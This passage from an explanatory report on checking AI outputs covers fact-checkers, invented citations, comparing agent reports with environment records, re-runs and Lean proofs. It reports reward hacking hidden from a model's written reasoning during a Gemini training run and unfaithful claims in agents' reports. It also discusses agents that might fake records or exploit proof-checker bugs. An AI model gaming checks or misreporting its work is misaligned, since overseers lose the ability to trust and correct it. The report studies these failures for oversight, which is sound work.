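For cash, the auditor can skip the confirmation letters and get the information directly from the outside source's records. The rule is looser for receivables: if experience shows that customers don't reply, she may use shipping documents, later payments and similar evidence, which often reaches her through the company. If she uses neither confirmation nor direct access for a cash or receivables balance that carries a significant risk, she has to tell the company's audit committee.

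The blank form in step 2 is useful because people can sign a form that already states a balance without looking anything up, as the Singapore director did with his seven letters. But filling in the amount takes more effort, so fewer people reply. The standard also limits requests that ask for a reply only if the figure is wrong. These are never enough by themselves, because silence might mean that the figure is right or that nobody opened the letter.

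Step 2 would have caught Peregrine's post office box if Veraja-Snelling had found the address herself. It should also catch a fake customer domain, but step 4 might not, because a reply from belgacomics.com looks normal if the auditor wrote to belgacomics.com. An auditor who followed every step could still believe a lying trustee, unless she had reason to doubt him or also asked the bank. Under the standard, auditors should consider confirming the terms of complex or unusual transactions with significant risks, including any side agreements. This is the standard's main protection against misleading deals that are recorded accurately.

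The standard also requires auditors to examine an online confirmation service's protections against tampering. They must not use the service if the company being audited can override those protections, for example because it owns part of the service.

Auditors can't count an oral answer by itself as a response, so they have to find other evidence. American mortgage lenders follow a weaker rule that lets them confirm a borrower's job by phone. In a fraud in Atlanta, the people who answered those calls were part of the scheme.

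## Experiments on checking AI statements against outside sources

A long answer from an AI system can contain hundreds of factual claims, and the checker has to work out where to look for evidence on each one. Researchers have built AI checkers that do this with a search engine. Some now outperform specialists working alone at checking research reports, but even the best accept roughly a fifth of the unsupported claims.

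### Checking an answer claim by claim

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, give the example of a model asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. The model answered that there is normally a fee and that the number to call is 119. A checker would handle the answer like this:

1. It splits the answer into claims that can be true or false separately, here one about the fee and one about the number.
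2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for example by adding "in Japan".
3. It searches for sources without relying on any that the answer cites.
4. It compares each claim with the sources it found.
5. It marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

The people who checked this answer found a page stating that ambulances in Japan are free, so they marked the fee claim as contradicted.

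Step 3 matters because a checker who uses only the answer's own citations lets the AI choose the evidence it is checked against, much as Peregrine's auditor let her client choose the address for her letter to the bank. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) add in *DeepFact* that a cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that many claims have no citation.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, became the model for many later checkers. It uses a language model for every step and by default runs five Google searches per claim. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared SAFE with human checkers on 786 claims from AI-written biographies. SAFE agreed with the human majority on 84.48% of them, but it took 28 minutes and cost about 50 cents per answer, and its extra searches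 often returned the same pages. An older method that used a single Wikipedia page agreed on 69.97%. The paper's own program, which checked Wikipedia first and then ran one search, agreed on 89.31%.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can lose part of its meaning. If an answer states that a company's profits fell because it lost a lawsuit, both events may have happened, but the causal claim is false if the profits fell first. In *VeriFact* (2025), GPT-4o judged 56.7% of the claims that SAFE extracted to be incomplete, compared with 22.5% for a newer method. SAFE also discards claims it rates as irrelevant to the question. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) relays the criticism that this removes many claims that a search could have settled.

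Splitting an answer into claims also lets the checker judge each claim without the rest of the answer. Niwa and colleagues gave a small Japanese model, LLM-jp-4, claims along with the passages needed to judge them. It marked 54% as supported, close to the true share. When the researchers added the original question and the full answer, it marked 93% as supported, even though it was told to judge only the claim. The extra text had much less effect on GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.

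Some checkers save money by searching less. *EAVer* (2026), a checking agent, is instructed to search only when a group of related claims includes one it isn't highly confident about. It judges the other claims without consulting sources, so a false claim will pass if the checker confidently makes the same mistake.

### Claims in research reports

Huang and colleagues tested reports that AI agents write after searching the scientific literature, a harder case than biographies, which consist mostly of dates, jobs and film titles. They hired PhD-level specialists to check reports on questions the specialists had proposed from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests, which the researchers either knew were supported or had added an error to themselves.

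Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly. About four-fifths of these claims contained an added error, so rejecting every claim would have been more accurate.

The specialists then reviewed the same claims with an AI agent's verdict and evidence in front of them. The published percentages correspond to these counts for the 143 hidden tests:

- On 40 claims, the specialist had been wrong and the agent was right. The specialists switched to the right answer on 32.
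- On 23 claims, the specialist had been right and the agent was wrong. The specialists gave way on 4.
- On 16 claims, both had been wrong. The specialists corrected none of them.
- On the other 64, both had been right, and the specialists kept their answers.

Accuracy rose to about 80% in this round and to 90.9% after two more rounds with stronger agents. The gain seems to have come from the agents' evidence, because looking again didn't help in the 16 cases where the agent had missed the error too.

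Huang and colleagues also compared automated checkers on 621 claims. The table shows how often each checker accepted supported and unsupported claims, estimated from the checker's published accuracy, precision and recall. The last column is the likelihood ratio from the theory above, so a lower number means a pass is better evidence that the claim is supported.

| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted | Ratio |
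|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 41% | about 20% | 0.5 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 99% | about 80% | 0.8 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88% | about 24% | 0.3 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 92% | about 20% | 0.2 |

SAFE judges claims from short search-engine snippets and often marked a claim as unsupported because no snippet contained it. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that Huang and colleagues adapted for checking, tended to accept a claim if it found documents on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval, their own checker, searches for documents, then queries each one about its details. It costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a 200-claim report. Checking ten related claims together cuts the cost to $0.21 each but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

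These results probably overstate DeepFact-Eval's performance a little. Evidence from DeepFact-Eval and other agents persuaded the specialists to change the answer key, and Huang and colleagues warn that this process can tune a test to the agents involved.

### Whether a cited work exists

Citations are the easiest claims to check, because anyone can look up a title or open a link. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten AI systems. They counted an address as invented if it didn't open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Between 3.0% and 13.3% were invented, depending on the system. The rate was 4.8% for simpler models with search and 10.7% for two research agents that run many searches. The two agents differed widely, with a rate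 of 13.3% for Google's and 3.5% for OpenAI's.

Dead links in AI answers are easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that tests whether a web address opens. Dead links in GPT-5.1's answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6%, and the other two models also ended below 1%. The models were checking their own work, but the results came from the web and the archive, which they couldn't alter. By comparison, models in *GhostCite* (2026) that judged from memory whether citations were real averaged 38% accuracy, worse than guessing.

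Many authors evidently don't look up their references. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real works are missing from every database, so they subtracted the share of titles they couldn't find in papers from before chatbots were common. By August 2025, the increase was 0.27% of references in a sample of biomedical journal papers and 1.91% in a large collection of social science preprints. They estimated that about 147,000 invented references entered the four collections they studied in 2025. Moderators at the preprint server arXiv let through 78.8% of invented references, and when biology preprints containing them reached a journal, 85.3% were still there.

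Other studies count papers with fabricated references rather than the references themselves. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) cites a study in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one of every 277 in early 2026. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 such papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 3 such papers in the 2025 proceedings of one computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

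Rao and colleagues mention *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One case doesn't show how common invented citations are in court filings, but a judge or opposing lawyer can check for them by looking up each citation.

Careless lookups can also make real citations look fabricated. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers about AI could not be found. İlter published a correction in November. His software had copied references out of PDF files and often run an identifier together with the words next to it, so the lookup failed. When he reread the references from the papers' source files, he found 13 fabrications among 9,012 (0.14%), none of them among the 939 citations he had originally flagged.

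Nine of the 13 combined parts of real works with invented details. Two of these nine had the correct identifier of a real paper but the wrong authors and an altered title, so checking only that the identifier opens would have missed them. The checker also has to compare the title and authors. İlter's automated author comparison flagged only two of the nine, and he had to read the entries to find the rest.

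### Whether the cited work supports the claim

A real source may not support the sentence that cites it. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, fetched every page the reports cited, and used an AI judge to compare each sentence with its source. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 93.7% led to a page on the right topic, but only 47.7% of its citations supported the facts in the sentence. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 76.8%. Someone who only clicked the links would have found almost nothing wrong with either model's reports.

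When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported citations fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

Their method may be too strict. If a paragraph had one citation at the end, they applied it to every uncited sentence before it, though the paragraph's author may have meant it only for the last sentence. They also scored a citation as unsupported whenever the judge was uncertain. Newer models may also do better.

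People also misreport their sources. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 references to sources in medical writing. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and that 8.0% seriously misrepresented the source. The error rate hadn't improved since the 1980s. Misreported sources are therefore much more common than invented ones in published papers, and fixing them takes more work because someone has to read the source.

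### When an AI helps people check its own answers

*Confirmation bias* tested whether people could catch an AI's mistakes by researching its answers online. In its second experiment, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions, each with two possible answers, covered surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and Lojban, an invented language. Participants made a first guess, read a long answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

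Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list for a Lojban translation, for example, included a suggestion to look up the exact meanings of the two words that differed between the options.

The guidance didn't help. Participants with it chose the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people who did the research without seeing anything from the AI also scored 73%. Someone who did no research and accepted GPT-4's answer every time would have scored 75%.

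After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. They may have gained confidence whenever they confirmed any of its claims. A wrong answer to a legal question can contain nine correct statements and one mistake that decides the case. Someone could check five of the correct statements against sources without ever checking the mistaken one. All six AI checkers that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on side details.

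The guidance made participants slightly slower to accept GPT-4's correct answers but no better at rejecting its wrong ones. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested research questions were likely to help. The harm appeared only in the first group of recruits, not in a second, smaller group who earned $15 for each correct answer and didn't have to keep researching once they had reached a conclusion.

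GPT-4 had no incentive to mislead anyone in this experiment. A model trying to hide a mistake could do more damage by directing its checkers to claims that were true. The specialists in Huang and colleagues' study benefited from AI help, but they had formed their own judgments first, and the help came from agents that hadn't written the reports.

The two highest scores in the experiment, 90% and 88% correct, came from the group of ten people without AI help. Two others in that group got only 50% and 58%, so with such a small group, the high scores may reflect individual skill more than the lack of AI help.

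### Testing a checker with known errors

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes a way for a teacher to measure how often a checker misses errors and how often it objects to correct work. The teacher works out the right answer independently, prepares one sound version of a case, and makes faulty versions by planting an error in each.

Lavinda used a student chemistry experiment that produced 2.20 grams of adipic acid, 55.5% of the theoretical maximum. She made five faulty versions and entered these and the original into the free version of ChatGPT, each in a new conversation. She first asked it to calculate the yield and evaluate the results, then told it that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, and finally asked for a line-by-line check.

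ChatGPT found three of the five errors at first and all five after the second message. One of the two it had missed was in a version of the report that listed 2.20 grams of product but too little hydrogen peroxide to make more than about 0.8 grams.

The other changed 2.75 millilitres of the starting liquid to 2.75 litres. ChatGPT accepted this, recalculated with the larger quantity and reported a yield of 51.2%. After the second message it recognised the unit error but said that the yield would still be 51.2% with the right units. The correct figure was 55.5%. An AI may find an error without correcting it properly, so a supervisor has to recalculate the answer.

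Only the sound version showed a drawback to the second message. ChatGPT began all six replies to that message, including the one about the sound version, by saying that the assistant might be right or had good reason to ask. For the sound version, it kept the correct yield but added doubts that the data didn't justify.

This was a small pilot. Lavinda ran each version once, scored the replies herself and didn't know which model the website used. Some faulty versions also changed more than one detail. Her counts therefore can't be used as error rates for ChatGPT, but a supervisor could run the same test with many more cases.

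### Quotation checks in AI debates

In debate, two AI models argue opposite sides before a judge. Researchers often test this method with questions about a long story that only the debaters can read. The debaters quote passages to support their arguments, and software checks whether the exact words appear in the story. The judge sees which quotations are genuine and decides how well they support each side.

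Suppose the question is whether Anna sold her house, and one debater quotes the words "Anna sold the house". The software finds them in the story and marks the quotation as verified, but the full sentence is "Nobody believed that Anna sold the house." The software checks only whether the words appear in the story, not whether they support the argument, just as a working link doesn't show that a page supports a claim. The other debater has a reason to quote the rest of the sentence, which the software will also verify.

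According to *Confirmation bias*, experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debate than with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of checking quotations. Real AI systems are also right more often than that adviser, so simply trusting them is harder to beat. *Confirmation bias* reports no known published test in which human judges did better with debate or a similar method than with a leading model's own choice of answer. In the paper's first experiment, 192 people questioned an AI, and half of them first read its arguments for both answers. Those arguments helped when the AI was wrong but didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. These participants had no text to check the AI's claims against.

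Quotation checks could also help with research agents, which sometimes quote words that aren't on the cited page. But a web page can contain the quoted words and still be wrong, which isn't a problem when the source is a story and the question is what happened in it.

### Claims that sources can't settle

Niwa and colleagues had professional checkers review 1,913 claims from AI answers, at a cost of about $7.50 per claim. Sources supported 48.6% of the claims and contradicted 13.1%, so coverage was about 62%. For another 29.2%, the available pages didn't contain enough information, and the remaining 9.1% were opinions or other unverifiable statements. A longer search would have settled some of the rest, since the checkers had at most ten pages per claim, all from approved websites.

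The safest way for a supervisor to handle claims marked "not found" is to report them as unverified. Treating them as false would reject many true claims, as SAFE did with research reports. If the supervisor accepted them as true, a model rewarded for avoiding contradictions could learn to make claims that no source covers.

New research produces many claims that the literature can't confirm, such as an AI system's report of the result of an experiment that nobody has run before. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checker can only review what others have published and can't run experiments itself.

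Other claims need judgement even when there are plenty of sources. Lavinda has students ask a chatbot whether carrageenan, a food additive, is harmful. The evidence is mixed, so the students check that each cited study exists, record its design and limitations, and decide whether it supports the exact claim, rather than marking the answer right or wrong. A student can confirm that a study of mice found inflammation, but still has to judge what that means for someone who drinks a protein shake every day.

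Sources may disagree because one is out of date. Niwa and colleagues found that 46% of their questions had answers that could change over time, so they recorded the date on which each verdict applied. Sources may agree only because they copied one another. Ten news stories based on one press release count as only one piece of evidence, and pages written by AI can repeat the claim being checked. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026) gives a checking agent written rules for this, including ranking sources by reliability, testing whether they are independent and searching for evidence against the claim.

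When reliable sources still conflict, a single label doesn't show the disagreement. Niwa and colleagues settled disagreements between their human checkers by majority vote, but a majority vote doesn't prove the minority wrong. Huang and colleagues keep the evidence for each verdict so that a later checker can challenge it. They also reviewed cases where DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the answer key of SciFact, an existing set of scientific claims. After they accounted for ambiguous claims and for answers in the key that didn't match the evidence, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy rose from 84.6% to 94.7%.

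## Checking what AI systems did by records, re-runs and proofs

When an AI agent reports that it repaired a program or ran an experiment, people can't confirm the claim with a web search, because the work happened only on the machines the agent used. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. But this reasoning is the model's own account, and training can change what the model puts in it.

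### A training run that hid shortcuts

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut, or reward hack, is a way to get a good score without doing the task, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

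Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts in a period early in the run, 112 of them silently. If shortcuts rose by the same 26% as their signs, the model would take 1,260 in a similar period at the end, about 459 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have quadrupled, but someone who monitored only the wording would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

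The run was small and not part of any production model, and the features Google counted are signs of shortcuts, not proof. But in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the wording stayed about as common throughout, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Developers can still learn from a model's reasoning, since even at the end the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. Dragan and Popa cite the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

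Reasoning can be incomplete even when it is left alone, since 11.2% of the shortcuts were missing from it at the start. Models also differ in how well they control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this than any current model, on a benchmark that didn't exist when Google released the model. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. A supervisor therefore needs evidence of the model's actions from a source other than the model.

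### Comparing the report with the environment

An agent's environment is whatever it works on, such as files, databases and online services. Some tests of agents ignore what the agent writes and grade the state in which it leaves the environment. For a shop's customer-service agent, such a test might go like this:

1. The tester loads a fresh copy of the shop's database.
2. A simulated customer asks the agent to cancel order 17 and refund the $40 she paid.
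3. The agent works until it announces that it has finished.
4. The tester's software compares the database with the state that a correct agent would have left.

The agent passes if the database shows a cancelled order and a $40 refund, and every other record is unchanged. Without the last condition, an agent that refunded every customer would also pass.

The tester can still get the expected state wrong. If the shop allows either a card refund or store credit, a test that expects only one of them will fail agents that correctly chose the other. A test with the right expected state can also pass an agent that failed. If the shop's rules forbid the refund, the database should end up unchanged, so an agent that crashed immediately would pass.

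In real work, nobody has prepared the right final state, so the supervisor has to start from the agent's report. If the agent reports that it cancelled the order, refunded $40 and emailed the customer, the supervisor can look up the order in the database, the refund in the payment company's records and the email in the mail server's log. The payment company is a better source for the refund than the shop's database, because an agent that can edit the database could mark the order as refunded without sending any money. For the same reason, logs should go to a machine that the agent can't write to.

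These lookups have to be specific. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection pushed its changes to the wrong repository. A supervisor who checked only whether a push had happened would have confirmed the agent's report. To catch the error, she would have had to check which repository received the changes.

Checking a report line by line also misses anything the agent left out. If the agent deleted a backup and didn't mention it, the supervisor won't find the deletion by checking the report's claims. She can catch it by saving a copy of the environment before the agent starts, listing every difference afterwards, and looking for changes that the report doesn't explain.

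Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in more than a third of agents' reports, which is often enough to justify this work. An AI model can compare reports with records, but it will miss some unfaithful claims. Where a claim corresponds to a single record, as the refund does, ordinary software can look up that record without a model interpreting anything.

Looking up a record takes little work, but someone has to set up the logging before the agent starts. Some claims also have no useful record to check against. If an agent reports that it looked for other bugs and found none, the log can show which files it opened, but not whether it would have recognised a bug.

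### Running the work again

A log can show that an agent ran an experiment and got 73% accuracy, but not that the result is sound. To test the result, someone has to run the experiment again. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined whether outsiders would have what they need to do this for 24 automated research systems, 22 of them from the era of large language models. Twenty had public code, but only nine had public seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution traces (logs of its steps), which are needed to reproduce a run. The sample is small, but these counts are among the survey's more reliable ones, because the people who classified the systems agreed more about what was public for each system than about how autonomous it was.

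If an agent reports a result of 73% without giving the random seed, a reviewer who re-runs the work and gets 71% can't tell whether the agent misreported its result or the difference is due to chance. With the seed and the same software, she should get very close to 73%.

Even an exact match doesn't show that a method works. Suppose an agent tries a useless new method 20 times with different seeds, and its advantage over the old method varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of one percentage point. On average, the best of the 20 runs will show a gain of about 1.9 points. If the agent reports only that run, anyone who repeats it with the same seed will see the same gain, but a reviewer who uses new seeds will usually see most of it disappear. Ding and colleagues warned about results selected this way and recorded whether each system disclosed how it had chosen what to report.

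The re-run also has to start from the original inputs. İlter's citation checker misread PDFs, and it would have given the same wrong figure every time he ran it on them. He got the right figure only by going back to the papers' source files. If an agent has accidentally copied test answers into its training data, a reviewer who uses the agent's copy of the data will reproduce its inflated score, so she should download the data from the original publisher instead.

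Laboratory work has a similar problem with measurement. Ding and colleagues describe A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that reported making dozens of inorganic compounds. Other researchers later questioned how it had identified them. If the identification method is wrong, repeating the synthesis and the analysis will repeat the mistake.

Nine of the 24 systems ran in a closed loop, using the result of one step to choose the next without a person deciding. Ding and colleagues classed seven of these loops as mechanical re-runs, and the evidence for an eighth was its developers' own claim. Only one system had an external check on its results inside the loop, and it was built before language-model agents. So a research agent that reports verifying its finding may only have run the same code again.

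A full re-run can cost as much as the original work, but a reviewer rarely needs one. Suppose an agent ran 40 experiments at $500 each, and its main claim depends on comparing two of them. Repeating those two with three new seeds each costs $3,000, while repeating all 40 once costs $20,000. The reviewer could also repeat a few of the others, chosen at random, so that the agent can't predict which results will be checked.

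Checking takes the least work when a result is hard to find but easy to test. In FunSearch, which Ding and colleagues count among the clearest successes, a language model proposes programs, and separate software runs and scores each one. A reviewer can run the winning program without repeating the search that found it. Mathematical proofs can also be checked without repeating the work of finding them.

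### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that computers generally do the checking because there are so many steps. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians.

Suppose someone wants to prove that the square of an even number is even. An even number is 2*k* for some whole number *k*, and its square is 4*k*², which is twice 2*k*². This proof takes one line on paper, but Lean breaks it into much smaller steps and passes them to a small program called the kernel. The kernel accepts a step only if its fixed rules allow it, given the axioms, the definitions and the theorems it has already accepted. If someone had written that the square of 2*k* is 2*k*², the kernel would have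 rejected the proof.

Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a student or an AI model wrote the proof, so the writer's reputation and style make no difference. Unlike the interactive proofs discussed earlier, the method doesn't rely on random questions. But Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or add their own assumptions, so a reader has to check that the finished proof uses neither.

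In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Outsiders couldn't repeat the search because the company hadn't released the model (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). They could still check the proofs, and about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code.

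OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. A sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about computer-checked mathematics, points out that none of the three had Lean code.

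Lean's kernel should reject a step that depends on a wrong sign, so formalising the first manuscript would probably have exposed the error. But the three withdrawals are weak evidence that formalisation made the other manuscripts more reliable, because they all came from one mistake. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single mistake in a randomly chosen manuscript would more likely than not be in one of those, even if formalisation had no effect.

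Formalisation is getting easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that Taylor says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to formalise their own results. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who introduced the post, wrote that he would probably not have believed this in 2024.

The largest proofs are still hard to check. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had 13 million lines, and the mathematician who wrote the Xena post ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. Anthropic then gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled. This meant that Anthropic supplied the machine used to check its own proof. Nothing suggests that it tampered with the machine, but someone who distrusts the company should repeat the check on their own similar hardware.

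### Whether the theorem is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to decide whether that statement matches the claim in the paper. An example from Xena is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. A careless Lean version leaves out "positive". That version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the equation is true when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero.

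The kernel will block this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement unless the kernel has a bug. Mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. If someone defines a kind of number so badly that no number qualifies, every claim about all such numbers is true, and the kernel will accept a proof of it.

Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had posted the code alongside the papers without claiming that it always covered the main theorem, and Xena's impression is that some of the formalisations were unfinished. Someone who knew only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed that the check covered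 the whole result.

Reading a theorem's statement is usually much easier than reading its proof, but not always. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the theorem. He considers the proof the strongest evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong one would probably have made the statement false. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove.

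### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is itself a program and can contain bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was invalid, but Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, a separate checker.

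Lean's creator explained in a postmortem that Lean's kernel had skipped a check on part of a definition (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Nanoda made that check, but the old copy had a different bug, and the false proof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, and Lean's developers pushed a fix for theirs an hour after receiving the report.

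Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that separate checkers are worth the trouble. Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, knows of no case in which one caught an error that the main kernel had missed. He compares them to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that also fails when you need it. De Moura draws the opposite conclusion, because the false proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs and the current version of nanoda no longer had one of them. De Moura's argument is stronger for people who keep their checkers up to date. But a separate checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the kernel. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had copied that part of the design.

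Lean's developers responded by making more checkers available. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that runs a proof through the official kernel and four others. Claude wrote one of the four, con-leche, and a proof that it is logically consistent, under close supervision by the computer scientist Joachim Breitner. Con-leche can check Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. The consistency proof relies on the official kernel and on the consistency of set theory, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program. To guard against those bugs, the developers also made a version in another programming language.

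An AI agent told to prove a theorem might look for a bug in the proof checker's kernel instead of a proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, considers this a theoretical concern so far, because he hasn't seen an agent try it without being explicitly told to. He also reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge published in November.

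### What software proofs leave out

Programmers can also prove that software has a particular property. Anthropic (October 2026), in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. Proofs like this used to take years of expert work. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

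One of the proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is much stronger than ordinary testing, which tries only some of those inputs. But the proof as described doesn't show that the library gives the right answers, or that it works in multi-threaded programs or on larger inputs, and someone who uses the library probably wants those things too.

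Even when a proof covers a program's answers, the program may not do what its users want. Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a function that sorts a list of names, and specifies only that the output must be in alphabetical order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no names out of order. The programmer also needed to specify that the output contains exactly the same names as the input. These two conditions are enough for sorting, but nobody knows how to write a complete list of conditions for "a helpful customer-service agent".

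Even with a proof, someone has to inspect the specification, which is often much shorter than the program or its proof. If the agent also wrote the specification, it chose what the kernel would check, so the supervisor should read the specification especially carefully or write her own.

### Coverage, cost and what a pass shows

| | Records of the environment | Re-run | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
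| Claims it covers | Actions that leave a record outside the agent's control | Computations whose code and original inputs are available | Claims that someone can state exactly in formal language |
| Main cost | Setting up logs before the work starts | Computing time, up to the cost of the original work | Writing the proof and reading the statement |
| What a pass shows | The recorded action happened | The same procedure gives a similar result | The formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms |
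| What can still be wrong | It was the wrong action | The procedure or the data are flawed | The statement differs from what people care about |

Suppose a lender has an agent rewrite the program that calculates applicants' monthly income. The server's log can show that the new version is running. The lender can then run it on last year's applications, using its own copies of the payroll reports, and compare the results with the incomes its underwriters calculated. A proof could show that the program never leaves out a payment when it adds up a year's pay, even for combinations of jobs and pay dates that didn't occur last year.

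Checking the log takes the least work of the three and would catch a common failure, in which an agent reports a deployment that never happened. Re-running the calculation would catch most ordinary mistakes in it. A proof makes sense if the program will process millions of applications, or if a rare error would do serious harm.

But suppose the lender's underwriters had been treating one-off bonuses as regular pay, and the lender wrote the same rule into its instructions. The log would show the right version, the new results would match the old ones, and the proof would succeed. To find the mistake, someone would have to test the rule itself, for example by comparing calculated incomes with what borrowers earned the following year.

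## Experiments on AI checks that are not independent

The lender's underwriters and its new program agreed about bonuses because both followed the same mistaken rule. Agreement between two checks is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. An AI checker may share the mistakes of the system it checks, or it may consult a source that already contains them. The system may also have altered the measurement that the checker relies on.

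### Separately written programs

Engineers studied this problem in software long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

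Six programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But more than one program failed on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 127 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

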